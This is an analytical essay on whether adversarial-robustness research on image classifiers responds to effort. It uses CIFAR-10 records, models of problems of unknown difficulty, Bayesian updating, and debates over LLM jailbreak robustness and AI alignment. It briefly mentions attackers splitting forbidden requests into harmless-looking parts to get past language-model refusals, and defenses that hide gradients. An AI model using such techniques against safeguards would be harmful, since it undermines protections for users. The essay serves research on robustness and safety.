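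The choice of measure can change the conclusion more than the choice of ceiling does. Suppose an attacker gets ten randomly chosen images and needs to fool the classifier on only one. Against the 2017 network, the attacker succeeds about 99.97% of the time. Against the 2024 record holder, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, the attacker still succeeds about 95% of the time, because 0.7371 to the tenth power is about 0.047. Seven years of research therefore barely helped someone defending against this attacker, but more than halved the losses of someone who loses a fixed amount on every misclassified image.

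Progress looks slower if we count only mathematical guarantees. From 2020 to 2023, the record for certified accuracy on this test closed only 14% of the gap to a perfect score.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Researchers usually can't tell in advance how much work a problem needs, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt proposes a simple model for such cases. The problem has a fixed difficulty D, which nobody knows, and it stays unsolved until total effort reaches D. In the simplest version, D lies somewhere between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is then

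ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose matching people on the CIFAR-10 test takes between 100 and 1 million papers. At the start, the chance of success within 16,500 papers is ln(165)/ln(10,000), or 55%. Failing to reach human level so far would then be about as surprising as losing a coin toss.

If a million papers are certain to be enough, each doubling of effort had a 7.5% chance of bringing success at the start. After 16,500 papers without success, all the easier possibilities have been ruled out, so the next doubling has a 17% chance. If there was instead a 50% chance at the start that no amount of effort would work, the failure so far raises that chance to 69%. The next doubling then has a 5% chance of success, compared with just under 4% for each doubling at the start.

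Someone who accepts these numbers should be more pessimistic about ever solving the problem, but slightly more optimistic about the next doubling of effort. That doubling now takes 16,500 papers, while the first took 100, so the chance of success per additional paper is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already made.

This model fits a target, such as human-level accuracy, better than the whole record. Robust accuracy rises gradually, so researchers know more than whether they have reached the target. Cotton-Barratt accepts that such knowledge should override the simple model. For example, people can see that another $100 spent today won't produce a working fusion reactor.

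The model also shows when evidence about difficulty should change priorities. In Cotton-Barratt's simplest formula for the value of research, tractability is

p / ln(y/z),

where p is the chance of success by the time effort grows from z to y. If y is ten times the effort so far, the logarithm is 2.3, and if y is a thousand times the effort so far, it is 6.9. With the same p, being wrong about the difficulty by a factor of a hundred changes the estimated value only threefold. Evidence that a problem is impossible matters far more, because it can bring p close to zero. The CIFAR-10 record suggests that human-level robustness is expensive, but the steady gains up to 2024 don't look like those of an impossible problem.

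### Logarithmic returns across a field

A research field contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that its total output should also rise with the logarithm of effort. Suppose a field has ten problems that take 1 unit of work each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally useful. Solving the first ten takes 10 units, the next ten 100 and the last ten 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore yields roughly the same benefit.

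This pattern can appear even when researchers don't know which problems are easiest. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of effort, each extra unit yields about a quarter as much as it did after 200 units, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

If effort grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise linearly over time. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed this pattern in major scientific discoveries in 1978. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has also stayed roughly constant, although research spending has grown exponentially. The pattern can fail early in a field, when returns may be higher, and late, when they may be lower. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than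 all the others.

Paper counts allow a rough test on CIFAR-10.

| Period | Papers at start and end | Doublings | Rise in best robust accuracy | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 150 to 1,000 | 2.7 | 15.5 | 5.7 |
| 2019 to 2024 | 1,000 to 9,000 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 9,000 to 16,500 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The returns up to 2024 are close to logarithmic. If we treat them as logarithmic, most of the early slowdown came from the field growing more slowly. The number of papers grew about 2.6-fold a year until 2019 and about 1.6-fold a year for the next five years, so each doubling took longer.

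The third row does not fit the pattern. At 4.5 points per doubling, the best score should have risen by about 4 points after 2024, but it rose by 1.3. Returns may have fallen, as they would near a ceiling. However, the paper count is a poor measure of effort on this test, and has probably become a worse one. Most recent papers concern other problems, so work on robust image classifiers may not have grown at all. Different people also compiled the counts using different rules, and the 2017 figure covers only two years of papers, so the agreement between the first two rows could be partly luck.

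### Research productivity

Economists have measured falling returns in many industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) models growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that research effort was rising substantially while productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

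The same calculation for CIFAR-10 divides each year's percentage fall in the error rate by the number of papers written that year. From 2017 to 2019, the error rate fell by about 15% a year while researchers wrote about 425 papers a year. From 2019 to 2024, it fell by about 8% a year while they wrote 1,600 papers a year. By this measure, productivity per paper fell about sevenfold.

But progress can be highly sensitive to effort even when each researcher contributes less than before, as Moore's law shows. If the chip industry went back to its early number of researchers, with each as productive as researchers are today, chip density would grow at about an eighteenth of its present rate, so a doubling that now takes two years would take about 36.

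How far productivity fell depends on the scale used to measure it. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises this objection to Bloom and colleagues, agreeing that ideas are getting harder to find under their specification but asking why that specification should be the benchmark. The same CIFAR-10 scores and paper counts show the return falling by about a fifth between the two periods when it is measured in points per doubling of papers, and by 85% when it is measured in percentage error reduction per paper.

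### Hard problem or wrong approach?

When an attempt fails, the approach may be flawed, or it may be valid but need more time because the problem is hard. The economist Nicholas Wu models this uncertainty in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). In his model, a researcher divides effort among several approaches and can spend resources to think of new ones. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

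How much we can learn about a problem's difficulty from a failure depends on how researchers spread their effort. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. Suppose also that a valid approach succeeds on average once per year of work if the problem is easy and once per ten years if it is hard.

| Four years of work without success | Chance that the problem is hard |
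|---|---|
| Before any work | 50% |
| All on one approach | 62% |
| One year on each of four approaches | 79% |

If a researcher spends four years on one approach and it fails, the most likely explanation is that the approach is flawed, so the researcher learns little about the problem. Bad luck in choosing approaches is a much less plausible explanation when four different ones fail.

All eight main CIFAR-10 records used adversarial training, so the slow rise in those scores resembles the second row. Researchers also tried detectors, purifiers, randomised networks and certified defenses, so the field as a whole is closer to the third row. Those attempts are weaker evidence than four thorough ones would be, though, because many designers stopped once their defense withstood a weak attack and never found out how well their idea could work.

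In Wu's model, the best strategy alternates between new approaches and abandoned ones. Repeated failure with other approaches suggests that the problem is hard, so an abandoned approach may have needed more time. If the difficulty were known, there would be no reason to return to it. Robustness research has followed this pattern at least twice. Data augmentation did not beat early stopping in 2020 but became useful a year later when combined with weight averaging. Vision transformers fell short on CIFAR-10 for years before one achieved the best published score.

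Wu also considers a researcher who depends on a funder and receives only part of the reward for success. This researcher tries too few new approaches and spends too long on each. If academic incentives work similarly, a field can progress slowly because its researchers try too few approaches, even when a broader search would speed up progress.

### Would more or less effort have changed the record?

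Thousands of papers and a gain of 30 points don't by themselves show that effort does little, because effort never varied independently of everything else. Computing power, generative models and the number of researchers all grew over the same years, and no second field started from the same point in 2017 with a tenth of the people to serve as a comparison.

Slow gains may also be both a result and a cause of reduced effort, since researchers have less reason to stay with a problem once gains become rare. The number of works entering the leaderboard fell sharply after 2020, when gains had already begun to slow. A period with few new entries can then look like proof that the problem is stuck, although one group beat the record in 2025.

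Much of the effort went into defenses that never worked. This lowers the average return but does not show what well-directed effort would have achieved. Not all of that effort was wasted, because researchers could not know beforehand which defenses would fail. They could have avoided only the work that better testing would have stopped early.

A few ideas about training data also account for much of the gain in robust accuracy. About half of the rise from 2017 to 2024 appeared only in methods that added photographs or synthetic images, often along with larger networks. The effect of extra effort therefore depends on whether it would have produced those ideas sooner.

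Halving the number of robustness researchers would probably not have delayed the use of unlabelled photographs by much. At least two groups published the idea in 2019, and one of them might still have had it. Using synthetic images depended on good diffusion models, which other researchers developed for making pictures. More work on robustness in 2018 could not easily have replaced those models. These cases suggest that the number of robustness researchers had fairly little effect on when the largest gains came.

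On ImageNet, by contrast, researchers had put too little effort into scaling up adversarial training, even though the field as a whole was large. AdvXL's 11.4-point gain relied on large transformers and web-scale image collections that ordinary classifiers already used, so a group with enough hardware might have achieved much of it earlier.

### How far should one record move a belief?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that doubling the work on another hard problem in AI safety would hardly change the outcome. How much the record on image classifiers changes that estimate depends on two numbers.

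Slow returns are evidence that robust image classification resists effort. If the chance of seeing such slow returns is 80% when it resists effort and 40% when it responds to effort, they are twice as likely in the first case, a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio should not be very large, because logarithmic returns would make progress slow down even if effort kept working.

The other number is the similarity s between the two problems. In this simple model, s is the chance that they share whatever makes a problem resist effort or respond to it. With probability 1 − s they are unrelated, and the image record carries no information about the other problem. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

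P(resists | record) = 0.5 × [s × 0.8 + (1 − s) × 0.6] / 0.6,

where 0.6 is the overall chance of slow returns before anyone knows whether robust classification resists effort. The table also gives results for weaker and stronger evidence. The chance of slow returns on a problem that responds to effort is 64% in the weak case and 20% in the strong one.

| Similarity s | Weak evidence (ratio 1.25) | Moderate evidence (ratio 2) | Strong evidence (ratio 4) |
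|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 54% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| 1 | 56% | 67% | 80% |

With moderate evidence and a similarity of 0.25, the belief moves by four percentage points. Someone who started at 20% for both problems would move to 23%. A large change requires both strong evidence and a close match between the problems.

Several independent records would justify a larger change. If five different problems each had a similarity of 0.25 to the new one and all showed slow returns with a ratio of 2, the belief would rise from 50% to 70%. But a slow record gives almost no evidence if someone chose it as the slowest of five problems that either all respond to effort or all resist it. The chance of finding at least one slow record is 92% if all five respond and almost 100% if they all resist, so the ratio drops to 1.08. Robust image classification is well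 known partly because progress has been so slow, so anyone who cites it alone should allow for this selection.

The right value of s is a matter of judgement. Robust classification is a worst-case problem, in which an attacker needs only one weakness, and many safety problems share this feature. But robust classification also has an exact score, a fixed perturbation budget and cheap experiments. Most safety problems lack these advantages, which could make them harder to improve through effort, even if the underlying difficulty is different.

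### What researchers conclude from the record

Rando and colleagues are the most pessimistic, warning that "yet another decade" of work, this time on language models, may fail to bring meaningful progress. They argue that the image problem is easier to define and test, yet remains largely unsolved. An attack on an image either changes the classifier's label or doesn't, and software can search for the worst case by following gradients. With language models, researchers disagree about what counts as harmful output, attackers can write almost anything, and people still find stronger attacks than automatic methods do.

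Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that stopping a language model from giving instructions for explosives might be easier than robust classification, because the model should never give them in any context, whereas a classifier must still label a cat as "cat". They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Another objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They grant that this may be true of average attacks but think the worst case has barely improved. They recommend using exact, limited problems for scientific work and studying real security risks separately, with different standards for each.

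The title of their paper says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". That would be too strong a claim about image classifiers, whose error rate under attack has more than halved. Their comparison is more convincing as an argument about measurement. Without an agreed score, researchers can't tell whether their effort is working, and image researchers had trouble telling even with one.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from the same record that both the methods and the test should change. They argue that meaningful progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, because scaling alone would take an impractical amount of compute. They also want attack rules to exclude images whose correct label is no longer visible. This would keep researchers from working on errors that no classifier could avoid, though it would not make any network more robust.

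Wang, Li and colleagues, who developed AdvXL, blame a lack of scale for the slow progress. They say adversarial training lags behind the rest of machine learning because researchers concentrated on small networks and tiny datasets. Even after 5 billion training samples, they saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. One of their comparisons shows how small experiments can mislead researchers. When trained only on ImageNet, a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had a robust accuracy of 54.2%, and a vision transformer had 53.0%. With larger versions of both and 400 million added web images, the transformer led by 62.2% to 58.5%. The AdvXL team's optimism applies best to ImageNet, where nobody had tried such scale before. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues did increase scale and found diminishing returns.

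Another view is that robustness to small pixel changes was a questionable target from the start. Rando and colleagues describe the pixel limit as a simplified stand-in for real security, citing *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. If the target was poorly chosen, slow progress towards it is a poor guide to how well researchers could protect a deployed system, which might have other defenses and face attackers who can't see its weights. The counterargument is that an unrealistic problem can still be informative, because a field that struggles with a simplified version has little reason to expect more success with the full one.

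The dispute over AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, predates most of the record. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), a LessWrong forum post, Zack M. Davis quotes a 2018 exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, expected training by gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, which a powerful intelligence could find and exploit. He doubted that any feasible amount of computing power would remove them, but would still have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow $1 billion to work on the problem if Goodfellow could use it productively. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work given enough network capacity and data.

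Later results support part of each position. More data and larger networks raised robust accuracy, as Christiano expected, and Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts roughly human-level accuracy with unlimited amounts of both. By the same formula, reaching roughly human level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about how much computing power is feasible. Both forecasts were about systems far more capable than image classifiers, so neither has been tested directly.

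Davis is hopeful, mainly because the attacks in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments also misled people, which suggests that adversarially trained networks had learned categories closer to human ones. In the comments, Wei Dai replied that adversarial training seems to treat symptoms by making a network rely less on particular features. Dai also pointed out that the method needs a list of permitted attacks and correct labels for the attacked inputs. Image researchers can assume that a slightly altered cat is still a cat, but nobody has a similar rule for judging the unfamiliar plans a very capable AI might propose. Human judgement may also have adversarial examples of its own.

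Dai's objection weakens the analogy between adversarial training and alignment. If adversarial training doesn't carry over to alignment, neither its successes on images nor its slow returns give much reason for hope or despair about alignment. Dai also raised the concern that if the first very powerful systems learn the wrong values, a solution that arrives ten years later may not help. When a problem has a deadline, sensitivity to effort matters mainly because it affects how much sooner extra work would produce a solution.

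### What AI-run research could test

If AI systems can do robustness research with little human help, they could supply far more effort than the field has ever had. Researchers could then also vary the amount of effort while keeping everything else the same, an experiment missing from the historical record.

One experiment would start many separate research programs from the same code, data and published knowledge. Some would get one unit of AI research time, others 10, 100 or 1,000, with several programs at each level. Every program would have the same compute limit for its final training run, perhaps the 10²¹ FLOPs of the current record, so that those with more research time could not simply train a larger network. If returns were logarithmic, each tenfold increase in research time would raise robust accuracy by about the same amount. If robust accuracy hardly changed between 10 units and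 1,000, the problem would be insensitive to AI research time at that level of training compute.

A second comparison could hold total research time fixed and vary how it is spent, with some programs developing one approach in depth and others trying a hundred. Wu's model suggests that failure across many approaches would be better evidence that the problem is hard than failure of a single approach. Small trials would limit the compute needed. A training run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs would take about seven hours on the chip that needs 40 days for the record run, so one such chip could run a thousand trials in less than a year. However, the reversal between ConvNeXt and the vision transformer shows that the best idea at small scale may not be the best at large scale.

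The experiment would also need much stronger testing than robustness papers usually contain, because more research effort produces more chances for a false success. If retraining the same network typically shifts its score by 0.3 points, the best of 1,000 useless changes will look about one point better than the original. Testing on new images would remove most of this error. A defense could still look robust because it hides its gradients, so a separate group of AI attackers would have to design an adaptive attack for each promising defense, with the same attack budget for every program. In AutoAdvExBench, the best combination of agents from 2025 broke 37% of research defenses, which would not have been reliable enough for that job.

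A thousand copies of one AI model may also think of the same few ideas, so a thousandfold increase in research time would not be equivalent to having a thousand times as many independent researchers. A flat result could then reflect a lack of variety rather than a hard problem. Using programs based on several different models would help distinguish these explanations. A large gain would be easier to interpret. If the programs with the most research time reached 85% within the same training budget and their defenses survived attack, the slow returns of the past decade would have come mostly from too little or misdirected effort.
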